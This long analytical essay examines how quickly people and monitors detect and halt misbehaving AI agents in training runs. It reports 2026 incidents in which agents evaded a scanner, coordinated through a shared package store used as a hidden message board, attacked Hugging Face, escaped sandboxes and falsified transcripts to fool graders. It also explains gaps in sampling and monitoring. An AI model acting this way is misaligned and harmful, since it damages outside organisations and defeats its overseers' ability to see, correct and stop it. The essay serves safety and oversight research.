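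In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and evaded a scanner that had blocked its first attempt. It said it was evading the scanner, both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI doesn't say whether a user, a researcher or a monitor noticed first. It also gives no dates for the pause, except that limited access had been back for several weeks by July 20.

The "low-severity" actions that OpenAI's new safeguards missed in replays included a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The command timed out before it ran, so the outcome was trivial, but what the model attempted was less so. thezvi argues that developers should count an attempt as an incident even when something prevents it, and this is a good example of why.

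### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on July 20. The same day, its security staff found evidence that agents the company was evaluating had attacked Hugging Face nine days earlier.

The attack came from an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the behavior to training. In a training run on May 12, an agent missing a file it needed asked other agents for it by leaving a note in Artifactory, a store of software packages that many jobs shared. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by May 26 some agents had reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board and also saw forbidden internet access. This is the earliest known point when people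 at OpenAI could have acted, about 46 days before the attack.

The second opportunity came on June 27, when a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The staff may have thought that the hacking test explained the signs of hacking, which would have been an understandable mistake.

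Late on July 4, the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline. This time responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control. They had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI had repaired the software and resumed running the same kind of agents on the same kind of tasks. Incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board, although on-call staff had identified it eight days before the outage investigation.

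Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more gently that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' account fits the events of June better, because the tool raised an alert, the responders understood much of what was happening, and people decided that the run could continue.

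### What a reader would have found in the transcripts

OpenAI gave outside researchers about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, along with the messages from the main board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the board had about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. One wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Others recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

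The first message on that board dates from July 8, about two and a half days before agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. A person who opened the right transcript that evening could have stopped the attack in time, but finding it by chance would have been hard. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a few hours after the first message just over 50 had found the board. If 30,000 were running (an invented figure within that range), a person would have had to read about 1,800 random transcripts for a 95% chance of opening one of those 50. Once 1,200 agents had taken part, reading 74 would have been enough, but by then the attack was over. METR had to leave much of the transcript reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

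Security staff had known about an earlier version of the board since June, so they could have searched for new messages when the evaluations restarted instead of relying on luck.

The transcripts were also less trustworthy than they looked. Agents tried to falsify their own records because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had obtained an answer. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but a reviewer would want to know which record they are reading.

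Training transcripts from before the evaluation offered an earlier and probably better chance. After the attack, OpenAI used its newest methods to review millions of past attempts. In one training run behind the model that did most of the damage, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, so a chart that counted every unauthorized message equally would have shown nothing alarming. But serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. The review also found more cheating and more probing of the surrounding systems as training went on. Some of this behavior had earned full reward, so the updates reinforced it.

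Impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have taken away much of the motive to cheat, and someone could have identified them from test results without reading transcripts. This is easier to recommend now than it was in June, because a task that no model has solved may be hard rather than impossible.

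### OpenAI didn't stop the attack

The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13. According to METR, it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI ended them because of the attack.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

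On July 19 at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's network. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to that security tool, and created an administrator account. Nobody had yet connected this activity with Hugging Face.

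Responders made the connection on July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to its own break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. OpenAI's tool had raised the alert, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's records to learn what the agents had done outside the company.

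About eight and a half days passed between the first theft of Hugging Face's data and the first halt. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop a run for most of that time, so the shutdown that followed is a better measure of how fast the company could stop one. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by the end of July 20. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work using the family of models most responsible for the attack, and on July 25 the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives. On July 29, it found one more checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too. A single experiment can be stopped in seconds, but stopping a model requires finding every copy, which took nine days even with the whole company involved. The technical report gives no date for bringing the model back.

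### The August pauses

OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, because of the attack and Astra's possible hacking abilities. OpenAI has not said that any of the paused runs had triggered an alarm. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On July 19, however, agents running on a different internal model from the same family as Astra found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

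OpenAI hasn't published the dates of the two-week pause. Its August 18 post describes the pause in the past tense, so the pause probably began by August 4. OpenAI still had its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold when it published the post. The word "planned" doesn't make clear whether OpenAI had stopped this run partway or delayed its start.

Precautionary pauses like these don't depend on anybody spotting a bad sample, so they work well when many runs share a weakness, such as the one in OpenAI's sandboxes. They are hard to judge afterward because nobody can know what would have happened had the runs continued.

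### Anthropic looks at its own records

When OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic investigated its own evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. They had happened in another organization's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find these incidents.

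Outside testers found other incidents. In early August, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. UK AISI also discovered on July 28 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used real external accounts and services outside the limits of a test. OpenAI says the institute's security monitoring had detected unusual data transfers.

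Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. As of August 31, Anthropic said that "the majority of RL has resumed", while some environments were still waiting for a person to review them and others for a better classifier. A developer can in principle remove one group of environments and keep training on the rest, which disrupts training less than halting the run. But Anthropic's wording suggests that a good deal of its RL had stopped, though its post doesn't give the share.

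The three incidents happened in evaluations, so the paused environments had not caused them directly. Anthropic suspects the environments because of an experiment in which it trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found easy to cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own reward. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models.

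This is decent evidence that flawed environments can produce the kind of behavior seen over the summer. It doesn't show how much they contributed to the actual incidents. The experiment used only flawed environments, whereas a normal run mixes them with many sound ones. Also, another language model simulated all the results of the model's actions.

### The training run of September 20

The model that reached an outside chatbot in September did so during a real training run, while OpenAI's new monitors were running. It took roughly two and a half hours for someone to stop the run. Detection took at most about a tenth of that time, and deciding took almost all of the rest.

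OpenAI says that the run "did not stop automatically as expected", and that this caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. The staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the problem was too minor to trigger one. If so, the safety feature slowed their response. A screen that showed "automatic stop failed" instead of an ordinary running job would have cleared up the confusion.

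NDTV reports that OpenAI then paused some tool-based training, evaluation and inference for its most capable models. According to The Insider, this was the company's second pause in three months. The pause ended on October 1.

OpenAI spent part of the pause having teams of its own agents attack its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI had already strengthened these environments after July, so the second pause seems well justified. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without releasing a new version.

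OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, and the agents in July were very persistent.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became public about a week after the September incident, but it was a separate matter. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not one of those whose training OpenAI had paused. In tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. OpenAI still hopes to put the same base model through more RL.

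### The cases compared

Detection time in the table is the time from the first known misbehavior of the relevant kind to the first alert or sighting. The April freeze and the August pauses have no detection time because they did not follow from a single event.

| Case | Who or what noticed | Detection time | What stopped | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, February (training) | Anthropic; person or software not disclosed | Probably three days or less | The run, with three days of training discarded | Not disclosed |
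| Anthropic's environments, April (training) | Automated review and staff | None | Changes to environments | About a month |
| OpenAI's long-running model, before July (internal use) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Employees' access | Not disclosed |
| Message board, May (training) | An internal OpenAI team | About two weeks | No halt disclosed | None disclosed |
| Artifactory break-in, June 26 (evaluation) | Security tool, on June 27 | About a day | Nothing | None |
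| Same break-in, July 5 | Alert after an outage | Nine days | Artifactory and cyber evaluations | About two days |
| Hugging Face attack, July 11–13 (evaluation) | Hugging Face first; OpenAI's security tool on July 19 | At most five days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | ExploitGym, then all work on the main model | No restart date given |
| OpenAI's RL pauses, July–August (training) | The July attack and tests of Astra | None | RL on models meant for deployment; largest planned run | Two weeks for the deployment models; largest run still on hold on August 18 |
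| Anthropic's summer pause (evaluation and training) | Investigation prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Not given in the August post | Cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| Outside chatbot, September 20 (training) | Monitor, then a person | Under 15 minutes | The run, then tool use by the most capable models | 11 days for the wider pause |

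Automated tools gave the first warning in June and September, and gave OpenAI its first warning on July 19. In response, people let the June run continue, stopped the July run after five and a half hours, and stopped the September run after two and a half hours. Together with the flags that Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed, this suggests that people had more trouble deciding what to do about problems than noticing them. But the evidence is lopsided, because nobody publishes a report when a reviewer correctly dismisses a false alarm, and neither company has said how many alerts its staff dismissed correctly.

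Human readers may have been the first to notice the problem in February. An OpenAI team saw the message board in May, but apparently no stop followed. None of the published accounts describes a labeler raising an alarm. This is weak evidence about what labelers could do, because these failures happened in long transcripts of tool use that labelers probably never saw.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it, but victims can only report harm they have already suffered. They may also not know whom to tell. Since July, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Some of them may have noticed the activity themselves, but probably few had traced it to a model OpenAI was testing.

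OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the team that saw the message board in May did next, or why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June. METR can't answer either question because its assignment didn't cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own investigation process. CIOL points out that OpenAI hasn't published how many jobs Control Room has ended, so later halts may have gone unreported.

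## How much can people read, and how fast can they react?

A person who wanted to read every sample from one of OpenAI's 2019 runs would have needed about 2,500 hours, or 15 months of full-time work. Ziegler and colleagues had their model write two million continuations of 24 tokens each. If a token averages three quarters of an English word (a common rule of thumb) and the person reads 240 words a minute (an assumption), the time is

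2,000,000 × 24 × 0.75 / 240 = 150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours.

This leaves out the book excerpts that the model was continuing, which a reader needs to judge whether a continuation is out of place. The excerpts were 32 to 64 tokens long, about twice the length of a continuation, so including them would triple the time to 7,500 hours.

For the best-known sentiment model, the labelers made 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each. These 20,000 samples equal 1% of what the model wrote during RL and take about 25 hours to read, not counting the excerpts.

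How much people have to read, though, depends mainly on how common the problem is. On the night of the accident, almost every sample was obscene by the end, so people would have needed to read only a handful of the two million.

### The same sum for a reasoning model

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the settings for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason about math, code and logic through RL alone. According to Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. That makes

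10,400 × 32 × 16 = 5,324,800 outputs.

Each output could be up to 32,768 tokens long for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. Most were probably much shorter, since the paper describes the model as generating "hundreds to thousands of tokens" to explore a problem. If the average was 5,000 tokens, or 3,750 words, one output would take nearly 16 minutes to read. Reading the whole run would take about 1.4 million hours, or a year's work for almost 700 people at 2,000 hours each. The total would be 280,000 hours if the average was 1,000 tokens, and 2.8 million if it was 10,000.

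The reading speed is also generous, because checking a mathematical argument takes longer than reading a novel. Even at one second per output, skimming would take about 1,480 hours, and nobody can judge 3,750 words in a second.

Keeping up with the run would be much harder than paying the readers. At $20 an hour (an invented wage), 1.4 million hours of reading would cost $28 million, which a frontier developer could afford. But if the run took 200 hours, about 7,000 people would have to be reading at every moment, day and night. The software would update the model every 69 seconds, so the model would change about 13 times in the time it takes to read one output.

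DeepSeek's paper credits three people, Zhibin Gou, Daya Guo and Ruoyu Zhang, with overseeing the final training phase and monitoring the training dynamics, which probably means they mostly watched curves. If they did nothing but read for eight hours a day, the three together would finish about 92 outputs daily. The R1-Zero run generated 650 batches of 8,192 outputs, and reading one batch would take them about 89 working days.

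R1-Zero dates from January 2025 and used no tools. Agents that write software or search for information take longer on each attempt, so a run may contain fewer attempts. But each transcript is longer, and the agent's actions can affect other computers.

### What a random sample can find

Since people can't read everything, they can read a random sample. Let p be the share of outputs that are bad and s the chance that a reader who sees a bad one recognizes it. Any single output then leads to a catch with probability ps. If the outputs are independent, all n of them fail to produce a catch with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catch is

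1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/(ps). The table gives the number of outputs for a perfect reader and for one who recognizes 70% of bad outputs. The 70% is invented, and people may do worse when problems are rare. The reading times are for the imperfect reader.

| Share of outputs that are bad | Outputs to read, perfect reader | Outputs to read, s = 0.7 | Time for 24-token continuations | Time for 5,000-token outputs |
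|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 42 | 3 minutes | 11 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 427 | 32 minutes | 111 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,300 | 5 hours | 1,100 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 43,000 | 53 hours | 11,000 hours |

The first two rows are encouraging for human review. A couple of people can find a fault that affects one output in ten within a day, however large the run is, because the number of outputs they need to read doesn't depend on the size of the run. R1-Zero, for example, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. If it did so in 5% of outputs (the real share may differ), an attentive reader would have a 95% chance of seeing it within 59 outputs. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it had software calculate the share of words in the intended language and added that to the reward. This division of labor is sensible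 because a person needs to notice the problem only once, and a program can then count it in every output.

In the last row, where one output in 10,000 is bad, R1-Zero's run would contain about 530 bad outputs, and a reader would need five and a half working years for a good chance of finding one.

Sampling also finds rare problems late. If people read a random share f of all outputs as the run produces them, each bad output has a chance fs of getting caught, so on average

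1/(fs)

bad outputs occur up to and including the first one caught. Reading 1% of the run with s = 0.7 means about 143. Surprisingly, p has dropped out. A rarer fault takes longer to reach 143 cases, but it reaches them before the average first catch all the same. That may be tolerable for bad text, but not for break-ins at other companies.

Many faults become more common during training, because RL reinforces rewarded behavior. Suppose that in a run of several weeks, a fault starts at one output in 10,000 and its share doubles every day. Three readers who together check 92 random outputs a day would have a better than 95% chance of catching it by the ninth day, when 2.6% of outputs are bad. Thirty readers working at the same rate would reach that point three days earlier, when 0.3% are bad. Random reading is therefore a decent defense against a fault that training reinforces, though it won't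 prevent the first cases.

The formula can also be too optimistic, because outputs often aren't independent. A broken task may spoil all 16 attempts at it. Suppose one task in 10,000 is broken this way and the others cause no trouble. A reader who spots every bad output has a 95% chance of finding one among 30,000 outputs from 30,000 different tasks. If the 30,000 outputs are instead all 16 attempts at 1,875 tasks, the chance falls to 17%. Reviewers who want to find broken tasks should read one attempt at each of many tasks.

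### Choosing what to read

Targeted sampling raises p by changing what lands on the reader's desk. If a screen flags a share a of all outputs, and those include a share c of the bad ones, the proportion of flagged outputs that are bad is

p × c/a.

If p is one in 10,000, a screen that flags 1% of outputs and catches 80% of the bad ones raises the proportion of bad outputs to 0.8% among those it flags. A reader with s = 0.7 then needs to read about 530 outputs instead of 43,000. At R1-Zero's assumed length, that takes 139 hours instead of 11,000, so a team of four could finish in a week.

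The gain disappears if the screen isn't sensitive to the fault. When c equals a, the fault is no more common in flagged outputs than in the rest, and when c is smaller than a, the reader would find more faults by reading outputs at random. A screen built to find break-ins could easily rank a wrong answer key among the safest items in the run. So it makes sense to spend part of the reading time on outputs that no screen has flagged, as OpenAI does when it sends a random 5% of unflagged traffic to its reviewer.

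Reviewers can also use what they know about a run to choose which outputs to read. DeepSeek graded R1-Zero with fixed rules because it had seen models exploit learned graders in large-scale RL. In the last RL stage for R1, it used learned graders for people's preferences only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because Guo and colleagues found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. At 512 outputs per step, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 outputs. Reviewers with only a few days would probably do best to start with those outputs, because the grader is easiest to fool in that part of the run.

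Another good time to read outputs is just after a change in the training settings. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's maximum output length at step 8,200, the model's performance and output length both jumped. The change was deliberate and apparently harmless, but a reader used to the earlier outputs would have had good reason to look again.

### Where the minutes go

Finding a bad output is only the start of a halt. Stop latency, the time from the first harmful output or action to the moment the run halts, has four parts:

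latency = noticing + alerting + deciding + executing.

The time it takes to stop a training run includes the time for a person or a monitor to flag activity as suspicious, for the alert to reach someone who can act on it, for that person to decide what to do, and for the stop to take effect.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags the activity. Its staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and Control Room takes up to 35 seconds to cut off the run. If each step takes the maximum time, the total is 60 minutes and 35 seconds, and the 35 seconds that made the headlines are just under 1% of it.

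This total doesn't include the time it takes to notice a problem, because the first target starts only once the monitoring system has surfaced something. OpenAI is moving toward checking its most important runs at least every 30 minutes, which could bring the total to about an hour and a half. When monitors miss the activity altogether, there is no limit on how long noticing it can take, and in July it took eight days.

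In the September incident, people spent almost all of the time deciding whether to give the order. Control Room didn't exist yet, but a faster way to carry out the order would have made little difference.

If R1-Zero's training run took 200 hours, it produced about 26,600 outputs and 52 updates an hour. During a delay of 60 minutes and 35 seconds, it would produce nearly 27,000 outputs, which would take one person 7,000 hours to read. The last 35 seconds would account for about 260 of those outputs and half an update.

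An hour's delay does little harm when a model only writes text, because the training run can be rolled back, but it can do more when the model acts as an agent. Suppose 1,200 agents, about the number on July's message board, each issue one command every ten seconds. They would issue 436,000 commands during the full delay, including 4,200 in the last 35 seconds.

A long delay can also leave the model itself unharmed, as it seems to have done in September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the reward in that run already penalized the behavior correctly, so the extra hours of training were probably not teaching the model to repeat it. During the delay, the agent could still get out of the sandbox the same way. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model anyway.

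A developer can save the most time by having software halt the run first and letting people decide afterward whether to restart it. If a probe flags an action after one second and triggers the halt automatically, execution takes 35 of the 36 seconds. OpenAI hopes to cut that 35-second delay to zero, which would save about 1% of the total time when staff use their full half hour, but nearly all of it when a monitor triggers the halt directly.

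### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Stock trading firms ran into this problem earlier, because their software could lose money faster than employees could work out what it was doing. On August 1, 2012, the American firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of faulty trading. The SEC, the US stock market regulator, reconstructs the morning in detail in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

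Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one, which still held an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old function on.

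When the market opened, 212 small customer orders set off the old function, which kept sending orders for each one without checking whether it had already been filled. The router sent millions of orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of stock it didn't want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other stock that it would have to buy back.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and described an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. The SEC still considered them an opportunity to fix the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

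When the market opened, senior employees saw the positions growing on a screen that, according to the order, "relied entirely on human monitoring." It gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The unwanted trades were collecting in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the position had grown at an even pace, it would have passed $2 million in about a second.

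So Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because those servers then started running the old function too.

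The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. At that rate, Knight would have lost about $307 million if its staff had been given 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and about $6 million if they had immediately ordered a stop that took 35 seconds. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

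Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one of its trading groups, but not for the router. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap before July. Knight also had a warning the year before, when it accidentally traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

The comparison is weakest on how easily the fault can be recognized. Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and any large difference would have meant trouble. A training run has no such simple count of misbehavior. Harm from an agent also needn't build up steadily. An agent may do nothing wrong for 40 minutes and then leak a password in one second, so halving the delay in reacting may prevent all of the damage or none of it.

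However, Knight's staff had some reason to hesitate before disconnecting, because the firm was handling roughly 10% of all trading in listed US stocks, for customers as well as for itself. A developer that halts a training run by mistake usually inconveniences only its own researchers.

### Why exchanges stop trading automatically

Stock exchanges have rules that halt trading without anyone having to judge whether a fall in prices is justified. For most of the trading day in the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops trading in all stocks for 15 minutes. A 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Each stock also has a permitted price range, and if its price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

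Speed is one reason for making these halts automatic. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, too short a time for a committee to debate the decision, and prices soon began to recover. Another reason is that a halt costs some traders money and saves money for others, so any official who had to order one would face pressure from both. If the exchange publishes the threshold in advance, traders and officials don't have to argue during a crash about whether to halt trading.

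An automatic halt works well only if the right quantity triggers it. Knight was buying 80 stocks and selling 74 others, so the effects on a broad index would have largely canceled out, even though the price moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks. A badly chosen threshold can also cause problems. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full closure after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities then withdrew it. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the halt could stop them.

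Every request for model output has to pass through Control Room, just as orders pass through an exchange. But an exchange halts trading based on price, which everyone can see, while a monitor's score is an estimate of whether a model is misbehaving, and people can reasonably disagree about it. Developers can still choose triggers that need little interpretation, such as a connection from a run that is supposed to have no internet access.

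### Why rockets now destroy themselves

For decades, a safety officer on the ground followed each large American rocket on tracking displays and could send a radio command to destroy it if it threatened a populated area. Launch ranges have been replacing these officers with computers on the rocket. The computers calculate the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors, and end the flight if it crosses a limit that engineers loaded before launch. SpaceX first relied on such a system for a Falcon 9 launch in February 2017.

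A rocket can go from normal flight to dangerous flight in seconds, and in that time the officer has to understand the display, decide and get a command through. The automatic system doesn't need a radio link to the ground, which could fail in an emergency. It also makes frequent launches cheaper because it needs fewer people and less ground equipment. Saving money was one reason for the change, so the change doesn't prove that the officers were bad at their job.

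One mistaken termination shows how much safety officials depended on their equipment. In May 2017, they ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, a small rocket that was flying normally. A contractor had set up the ground equipment incorrectly, so the officials lost the tracking data and had to assume the worst. That was the right rule to follow, even though Rocket Lab lost a working rocket. A developer whose monitor stops reporting could follow the same rule and lose much less.

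Automating the decision to stop doesn't guarantee a quick stop either. When SpaceX's first full Starship went out of control in April 2023, the automatic system ordered its destruction, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, according to Elon Musk, the company's chief executive. Almost all of the delay came from carrying out the order, and SpaceX had to strengthen the explosive charges.

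Rocket engineers have a great advantage over people who train AI models because they can use physics to predict where debris will land. They can draw a boundary on a map before launch, test the safety system against thousands of simulated failures, and let a computer enforce the boundary. Destroying the rocket also ends most of the danger, whereas cutting off a model's output doesn't stop programs it has already started. A few boundaries in a training run are nearly as clear, and software can halt the run when an agent crosses one. But nobody has a comparable boundary for when a model starts to fool its grader, so a person still has to read the transcript and decide whether that has happened.

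## How reliably do people notice a rare failure?

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research that followed. People reading transcripts from a training run face a similar difficulty, because nearly everything they read is harmless.

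### Half an hour at the clock

Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, and report when it occasionally skipped a step. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1% of the pointer's movements. Detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, at least half of the decline came in the first 15 minutes.

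A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call urging the volunteer to try harder did the same for a while. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, attribute this to the interruption, because urging people to pay attention had no effect by itself.

These results don't apply directly to transcripts, because a transcript stays on the screen until the reader moves on, while a skipped step is gone in a second. More complicated tasks have also given mixed results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with only three displays, performance declined from the first signal onward. Half an hour is a reasonable first guess for a reviewer's shift, and a developer could easily test it.

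### Seeing less or reporting less

A reviewer may miss more problems because they have become worse at recognizing them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. In this model, each transcript produces some level of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion averages 0 for harmless transcripts and d′ for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and the reviewer flags any transcript whose suspicion level is above a threshold t.

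With d′ = 2 and a threshold of t = 1, the reader flags 84% of bad transcripts and 16% of harmless ones. If the threshold rises to 2, they flag only 50% of bad transcripts and 2% of harmless ones, although their ability to tell the two apart, measured by d′, is unchanged.

Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether the threshold or d′ changes during a long watch. Broadbent and Gregory found that the threshold rose, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell. People may instead stop looking for part of the time. Klein and Feltmate point out that this would be hard to distinguish from a rise in the threshold combined with a fall in d′, because someone who isn't looking reports neither real problems nor false ones.

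The theory also explains why a sensible person might miss most rare problems. If p is the share of transcripts that are bad, a reader who wants to give as many correct verdicts as possible should use the threshold

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln((1 − p)/p).

When half the transcripts are bad and d′ is 2, t is 1. When 1% are bad, t rises to about 3.3, and the reader catches only one bad transcript in ten but still judges about 99% of all transcripts correctly.

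If missing a problem is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for the 1% case goes back to 1. A developer that scores reviewers on their share of correct verdicts therefore rewards them for missing rare problems.

### When the target is rare

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested the effect of rarity with an artificial version of airport baggage screening. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. The 30% miss rate matches the 70% recognition rate assumed in the earlier estimates of reading time, but failure rates in a training run can be far below 1%.

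*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect persists even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women in breast screening.

The usual explanation is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that radiologists miss as many as 30% of cancers, and that in more than a third of these misses they never looked directly at the area around the cancer. A reviewer who has read 200 clean transcripts could easily start skipping parts of long transcripts in the same way.

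People do worst when a rare target is also loosely defined. In an experiment from *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for both specific objects and anything in certain categories. When the category targets were rarer, people missed 37.5% of them but only 5% of the specific objects. This is a problem for a stop cord because people are supposed to catch faults that nobody thought to describe, and "anything else that looks wrong" is a very loose category.

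Software screening may help because it makes problems more common in what people read. In the earlier example, three stages of screening raised the share of alerts that were real from under 1% to nearly a third. If the baggage results carry over, people would also read those alerts more carefully.

### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the underlying difficulty in factories and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators are left with the part of the job that people do worst, without the practice that would have made them better at it.

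Bainbridge thought that watching for unlikely faults was humanly impossible and that automatic alarms had to do it. But someone has to notice when the alarms stop working, and operators won't check a system that has worked for months. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators also need time to understand what is happening. Those who ran plants by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An on-call employee who opens an alert at 3 a.m. has had no such preparation, and OpenAI's rule gives them half an hour to decide. Bainbridge advised making shutdown automatic when it is simple and cheap, which is largely true of most training runs.

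Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), distinguishes two ways people rely too much on machines. Complacency means checking a system too little, typically because other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias means giving too much weight to the system's advice, so that people miss what it fails to flag or act on a recommendation that is wrong. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and practice or instructions don't reliably prevent them.

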